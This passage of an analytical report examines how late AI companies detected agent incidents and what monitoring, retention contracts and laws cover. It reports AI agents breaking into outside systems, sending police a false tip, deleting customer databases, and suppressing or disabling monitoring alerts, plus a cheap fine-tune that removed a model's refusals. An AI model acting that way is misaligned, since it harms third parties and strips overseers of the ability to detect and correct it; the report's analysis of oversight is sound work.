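The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. The usual classifiers and monitoring had not been running on these tests. As at OpenAI, the lack of monitoring explains the delay, and the review began because another company had been embarrassed.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, to publish quickly, the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for METR. The incident was noticed late because no monitoring was in place in January and the July search missed it.

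SecurityWeek reports that the January session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. It also reports that the model described the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. A chain-of-thought monitor that looks for admissions of wrongdoing would therefore have had much less to find here than among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would have needed to check the systems' addresses against a list of permitted targets.

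Anthropic then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many large break-ins, though the scan would have missed an intrusion that left no obvious trace of internet access.

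The search did not establish whether there were less serious incidents. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the false tip. The tip was much less serious than a break-in, so the reviewers could have read the transcript containing it and still reported no further incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed how it runs its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. On 31 August Anthropic described a new real-time classifier that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. This addresses both the lack of monitoring and the delay in responding, because the task stops before anyone has read the alert. The October decision to cut off the internet suggests that Anthropic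 did not yet know how often the classifier would recognise an action like the false tip.

### Deleted databases in ordinary use

Agents' unintended actions have also harmed customers. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire live databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public register of AI incidents based on news reports. An AI model wrote this entry, so it is adequate evidence that the deletions happened but poor evidence of their number or details. OpenAI had warned of such risks.

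The users themselves seem to have noticed the damage. A business soon finds out that its database is gone, because everything that depends on it stops working. Detection may take only minutes, but this does little for a customer without a backup. That customer needed a check before the command ran or a rule that kept the agent away from live data.

It is unclear whether any OpenAI monitor examined these commands, so nobody can say from the outside which of the three causes applied.

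### What the companies disclose

Outsiders can calculate a detection delay only if a company publishes the dates of the action and its discovery. Until September, OpenAI had no standard way to publish either date. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

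OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. The framework sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will include. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. That could help with warnings like the one in May, which reached some employees but not the people who needed it.

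The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what is worth reporting. Publishing in batches also adds a delay, so the public may learn of a problem months after OpenAI's staff do, even if the staff noticed it the day it happened. OpenAI may have been late to disclose the wiki episode rather than late to detect it, but the difference would have mattered little to the people who ran the wiki.

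The table gives the delay for each incident with usable dates, measured from the first known harmful or unauthorised action to its discovery by someone who could respond. The May message boards have two figures because the team that noticed them did not get the tests stopped.

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Delay | Cause that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use a shared service as a message board | 12 May | Late May, by an internal team; 19 July, through a security alert | About two weeks; 68 days | A warning that nobody acted on |
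| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | Up to 5 days; 9 days | Nothing was watching the agents, after an earlier warning had gone unheeded |
| Claude breaks into real systems (earliest of three incidents) | April | Late July, in Anthropic's review | About three to four months | Nothing was watching |
| Claude breaks into a real system (fourth incident) | January | August, while staff gathered records for METR | About six to eight months | Nothing was watching, then a search missed it |
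| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September, in Anthropic's test logs | 72 days | Nothing was watching or a monitor missed it |

In most of these cases, the monitor was not running. This is partly encouraging, because a company can turn on a monitor much faster than it can invent a better one. But it also means the incidents provide little evidence of how accurate the monitors are. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor more of their tests, so later incidents should provide better evidence of how often a running monitor misses something.

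Five incidents at two companies are too few to estimate a typical delay, and selection bias in reports of misuse would probably make any average too low.

### From tests to public use

Most of these agents were not working for customers. Companies remove safeguards for cybersecurity tests, and an agent told to break into systems during a test is more likely to cause a real break-in than one doing office work. After the incident, OpenAI measured part of this difference by giving its agents the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in some cases more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is available to customers but which OpenAI did not use in the test, would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

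Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks could leave many attacks when a product is widely used. If one agent in 1,000 attacked outside systems under test conditions and one in 100,000 did so in a public product, ten million equally difficult tasks would still lead to 100 attacks. Few customers set tasks like those in ExploitGym, so the true number should be much lower. But customers sometimes unknowingly set impossible tasks, such as fixing a bug in software that the agent has no permission to change.

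Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face incident, so the models involved were not all experimental. The false tip is the incident most directly relevant to ordinary business use, because it involved a small public model, an ordinary web form and no instruction to attack anything. A business could give a browser agent an equally loose instruction, such as trying out the forms on a list of websites.

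In public use, the person harmed will often be the first to notice. Users can tell when their own database is missing, but they are much less likely to notice harm to a stranger, who may not know that an agent was responsible. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records for 81 days without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but it is a technology company with security staff, which few owners of old wikis have.

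Discovering an incident late may also be harder in public use, because the records are less complete. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so a search that began 72 days after a customer's agent sent a false tip would probably find nothing. Under a zero data retention contract, a search would find nothing even the next day. Deployers may keep their own logs, but they would need a reason to search them.

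OpenAI's 30-minute rule would also be harder to apply to customers, because most alerts would be false and each pause would interrupt a customer's business instead of the company's own research. A provider could reserve the rule for alerts about a few severe and irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database or entering a system the customer does not own. The false tip would probably not have been on that list.

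## What company documents and laws show about gaps in coverage

In most of the incidents that companies noticed late, nothing was monitoring the agents, and the companies could fix that by turning a monitor on. They are less free to monitor public use of their models, because some customers' contracts stop the provider from keeping records and other people run models that no provider serves. Laws require providers to report certain incidents but mostly let them decide how much activity to examine.

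### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not keep the customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI also promises, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that its staff cannot review this content. These contracts appeal to businesses with confidential work, such as banks and hospitals.

The contract leaves blocking monitoring in place, so OpenAI's software still checks each exchange as it happens. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

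The provider loses most of its after-the-fact monitoring. It can't recheck last week's exchanges with a better detector, or notice that several harmless-looking requests add up to something harmful. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a defender, but together they may suggest a planned break-in.

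OpenAI could still notice an account that sets off an unusual number of alerts, because its existing systems send it a limited signal about the type of activity they detect. But if neither of Houze's two conversations sets off an alert, OpenAI has nothing left to connect them. Zero data retention may therefore remove almost all coverage of harm spread over many requests, though it leaves coverage of single harmful requests largely intact.

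The zero data retention contracts don't cover everything a customer does. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through one of its interfaces until the customer deletes them, and may store some data for up to 24 hours to make another feature work. It keeps these records to run the product, and they do little for monitoring. Neither company's announcements give the share of traffic under zero data retention, so outsiders can't calculate how much it lowers coverage overall.

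### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic decided in 2026 that this gap was too dangerous for its most capable models. Under a rule that took effect on 9 June, described in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for 30 days when customers use Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable. It argues that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers can examine many requests together.

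By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and each access is entered in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Software deletes the records after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called data retention essential but warned that the rule carried commercial risks, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it expected to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models.

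In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, which meant Anthropic went without the records it had called essential. The public beta began in November. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers. A provider that monitors more than its rivals may lose customers to them, which limits how much coverage any one company can choose.

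### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose that a bank uses Fable agents to review loan applications. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describe a process like this:

1. Anthropic's software screens each request individually, as it would under an ordinary zero data retention contract.
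2. The prompts and responses go into the bank's own cloud storage, under the bank's encryption keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as one that exploits a flaw to get into a database.
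4. When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security staff collect it from their storage or receive it through their own software.
5. The bank's staff look up the underlying records and decide what to do.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems.

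It is less clear what Anthropic learns, because its announcement describes flags going directly to the customer and does not mention Anthropic receiving a copy. With OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September.

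| Arrangement | Where the content stays | What software can analyse | What the provider's staff can see | Who acts on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | Patterns over 30 days | Flagged content | Anthropic |
| Zero data retention alone (OpenAI) | Nowhere after the request | One exchange at a time | The type of activity | OpenAI |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud storage | Patterns over a rolling window | No content | The customer |
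| Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys | Patterns across related exchanges | Category and severity | The customer and OpenAI |

Sending the flag to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. An alert to the company whose stolen key was used for three weeks might have given the thieves far less time, because its staff would have known that they had not ordered the work. The customer should also hear about an agent's mistake, since the customer can restore a backup or remove the agent's access to a tool.

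The arrangement fails if the customer is the wrongdoer, because a fraudulent company would receive the warning about itself. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations and developed it with large banks and other well-known companies, which makes this less likely. Customers that don't read their alerts may be a more common problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to provide the staff to review alerts. If a bank's agents ran 200,000 harmless sessions a day and the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the bank would need about four full-time reviewers to check the 200 false alarms at ten minutes each. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates, so customers can't yet estimate their workload from it.

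Comparing records across customers may also become harder. If fifty accounts share a fraudulent payment link, their records may now sit in fifty separate stores under different keys. Anthropic wants to detect misuse that spans several accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software can compare accounts at different organisations. If it can't, the system restores coverage only of patterns within a single customer's traffic.

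The customer also holds the only copy of the content, so if its agent damaged another company's systems, an investigator would need the customer's cooperation to find out how.

### The privacy objection

Privacy is a serious reason to limit monitoring. Anthropic's customers told the company that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A provider's promise to protect its records is only partly reassuring, because thieves can steal any record it keeps and a court may demand it.

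Agents make the problem worse because their records contain whatever they open, whereas a chatbot's records mostly contain what its users chose to type. When the office assistant from the earlier example searches a mailbox, the provider may receive messages from people who have never used an AI model or agreed to any terms.

Monitoring can do harm even when no data leaks. People may stop asking about an illness or their employer's misconduct if they think a stranger could read the question. A mistaken flag can get an innocent user banned, and a mistaken report to the police could do them much more harm. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, so mistaken bans are not rare.

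Enterprise Frontier Safeguards addresses much of the objection about confidential work. Software still analyses every conversation, but only the customer's own staff read any of them, and they already have permission to see such material. They can also recognise many false alarms, such as a security test that their company ordered. CX Today cautions that the design does not meet every data-protection requirement or every rule about which country's authorities can control the data.

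This arrangement does less for the customer's employees, because their employer now holds a record of their conversations and has software that flags suspicious ones. A nurse who asks an agent how to report fraud at a hospital might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the question than a manager. The system is meant to detect serious misuse, not disloyalty, but the employer controls the stored conversations and can read them for other reasons.

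Individual users get no such choice. Anthropic already keeps the conversations of people on its consumer plans, and OpenAI's zero data retention does not extend to its Free, Plus, Go or Pro users. The strongest privacy therefore goes to the customers with the most bargaining power. This is partly defensible for monitoring purposes, because a vetted bank is less likely to be a front for fraud than an anonymous account. But most people with anonymous accounts are harmless too, and they may have just as much legitimate need for privacy.

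### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models leave a larger gap. Once someone downloads one and runs it on computers the developer doesn't control, the developer sees none of the prompts, responses or tool calls and has no account to ban. Private storage can't fix this because there is no provider to run the detectors.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US House committee, focused on China, investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairs published the findings on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The two are used about 120 million times a year in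 total.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. It had paid the developers nothing, so their sales figures would not reveal this use. Customers may not know which model they are using either. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

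These examples don't show how common such models are across the economy. According to the chairs' report, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository. But a downloaded model may be used many times or never. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, calls adoption of open models inherently hard to measure.

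The chairs are mainly concerned about dependence on China, which is a different problem from monitoring. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. That might reduce dependence on China, but it would not close the gap in monitoring, because Alibaba would be just as unable to monitor Airbnb's assistant if Alibaba were American.

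An open-weight model can make monitoring easier for an honest deployer. Airbnb could keep complete records and also run probes, which deployers of closed models can't do. Monitoring is difficult when the people running the model don't want to be monitored.

People who avoid closed models now give up less by doing so. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, an estimated $4,400 of work was enough to reduce the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. For cyberattacks at least, a ban from a closed model may no longer set an attacker back by many months.

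The committees cite attacks in South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have monitored the attacker's use of the model if the tool used its online service, but not if the attacker ran the model privately. Counting the attacks that involve open-weight models therefore overstates how many attacks nobody could have monitored.

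### Hosting companies and tool owners

Someone other than the developer may still be able to monitor the use of an open-weight model. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting service. A company that runs the model and sells access to it receives the prompts and tool calls, and can check them with the same kinds of classifiers as Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that only rents out computers usually knows who pays and how much computing they use, but not what they ask the model. An attacker with suitable hardware can run the model without using either kind of company.

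Hosts have little commercial reason to monitor closely. Classifiers cost money, and false alarms annoy customers, who can run the same model on another host. Switching is harder with a closed model, which only its developer and a few partners offer. Monitoring by hosts would probably work best if the large ones agreed on common rules or a law required it. Even then, it would become less effective as smaller models improved and more people could run a capable one at home.

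Tool owners can catch some of what hosts miss. A bank can stop a suspicious payment and an email service can block 5,000 identical messages, whichever model the agent uses. But this monitoring works only when an action passes through somebody's service, so no tool owner sees an agent write malicious software on its user's own computer.

The House chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot's model from such a list. A business could use the list to decide which agents need closer monitoring, but not to find out what any of them did.

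### What agent developers disclose

A tool owner can monitor agents more easily if it can recognise them and knows what their developers already check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined how much of this information developers publish. From 95 candidates, it selected 30 agents that could work with little supervision, change things outside themselves and handle a wide range of tasks. Each was also a public product that drew substantial interest or came from a large or prominent company.

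Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public information up to 31 December 2025, and another researcher checked each entry. The researchers did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The researchers found no public information for 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240), compared with about 8% of all other fields. Enterprise agents had the most gaps, with 66% of safety fields empty versus 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

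| What the developers disclosed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| Detailed records of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
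| Stable identifiers that websites can verify | 7 |
| Safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

An empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because a company may monitor its agents closely and publish nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The row on usage monitoring describes what customers can see of their own agents' activity, not the detectors a model provider runs in the background. The results are therefore poor evidence of how much monitoring takes place, though they do indicate how little outsiders can check. They are also a year old, and some developers will have published more since.

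Almost all of the agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three providers could in principle monitor most of them. But the provider often has only partial information about an agent. For example, businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to set up their own agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect how the model works. It could be unclear whether OpenAI, HubSpot or the business is responsible for a harmful action.

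### Duties to monitor and duties to report

A provider's use policy gives it grounds to ban a customer but does not require it to look for violations. The law often makes the same distinction. For example, a US federal statute requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but explicitly does not require them to monitor users or search for it.

| Source of the duty | What it requires by way of monitoring | What it requires by way of reporting |
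|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Nothing | Apparent material, as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep track of serious incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Monitor models after release, with some choice of methods | A first report within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved |
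| California's SB 53 | No minimum level, but large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The article comes closest to a duty to monitor because it requires providers to keep track of incidents, which they can't do without some way of learning about them. It does not specify how much traffic a provider must examine, how accurate its detectors must be or how soon it must find a problem.

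The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, commit to monitoring models after release. The code lists filtering and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

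California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The large developers' published frameworks must explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company must carry out any specific monitoring its framework promises, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

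SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either causes injury or death, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would not normally cover a deleted customer database or the fraudster's 5,000 emails.

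The reporting deadlines don't make companies find incidents sooner, because they start only when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic found its agent's false police tip after 72 days. If a reportable incident took that long to discover, a company could notify California on day 87 and still meet the 15-day deadline. A duty to report can even discourage a company from looking for incidents, since it doesn't have to report what it never finds. However, the risk of a lawsuit or an official investigation encourages it to look.

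Both kinds of duty have limits when a model's weights are open. The EU exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation rules. Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption, and their developers still have to report serious incidents. If the developers can't see how a model is used, they would have to learn about these incidents from victims, researchers or the press.

### California's suit and the EU inquiries

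On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A coalition of state attorneys general had demanded transparency from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is suing for violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, so the case does not rely mainly on the incident-reporting rules. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices.

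According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures use the same definition, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October finding that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring may therefore cover less in practice than it is designed to. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

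The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be at most $400,000, but it could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to do the latter could in effect impose a more detailed duty to monitor than any AI statute does. The San Francisco Superior Court has not yet ruled on the claims. They mainly concern OpenAI's own tests, so a win for the state might not affect how the company monitors customers.

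The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

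The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the break-ins. That argument is stronger for OpenAI's experimental prototype than for the models OpenAI was already selling, one of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the Commission accepts that the exclusion applies even when a test damages somebody else's systems, the Act will not cover some of the activity in which agents have caused the most serious known incidents.
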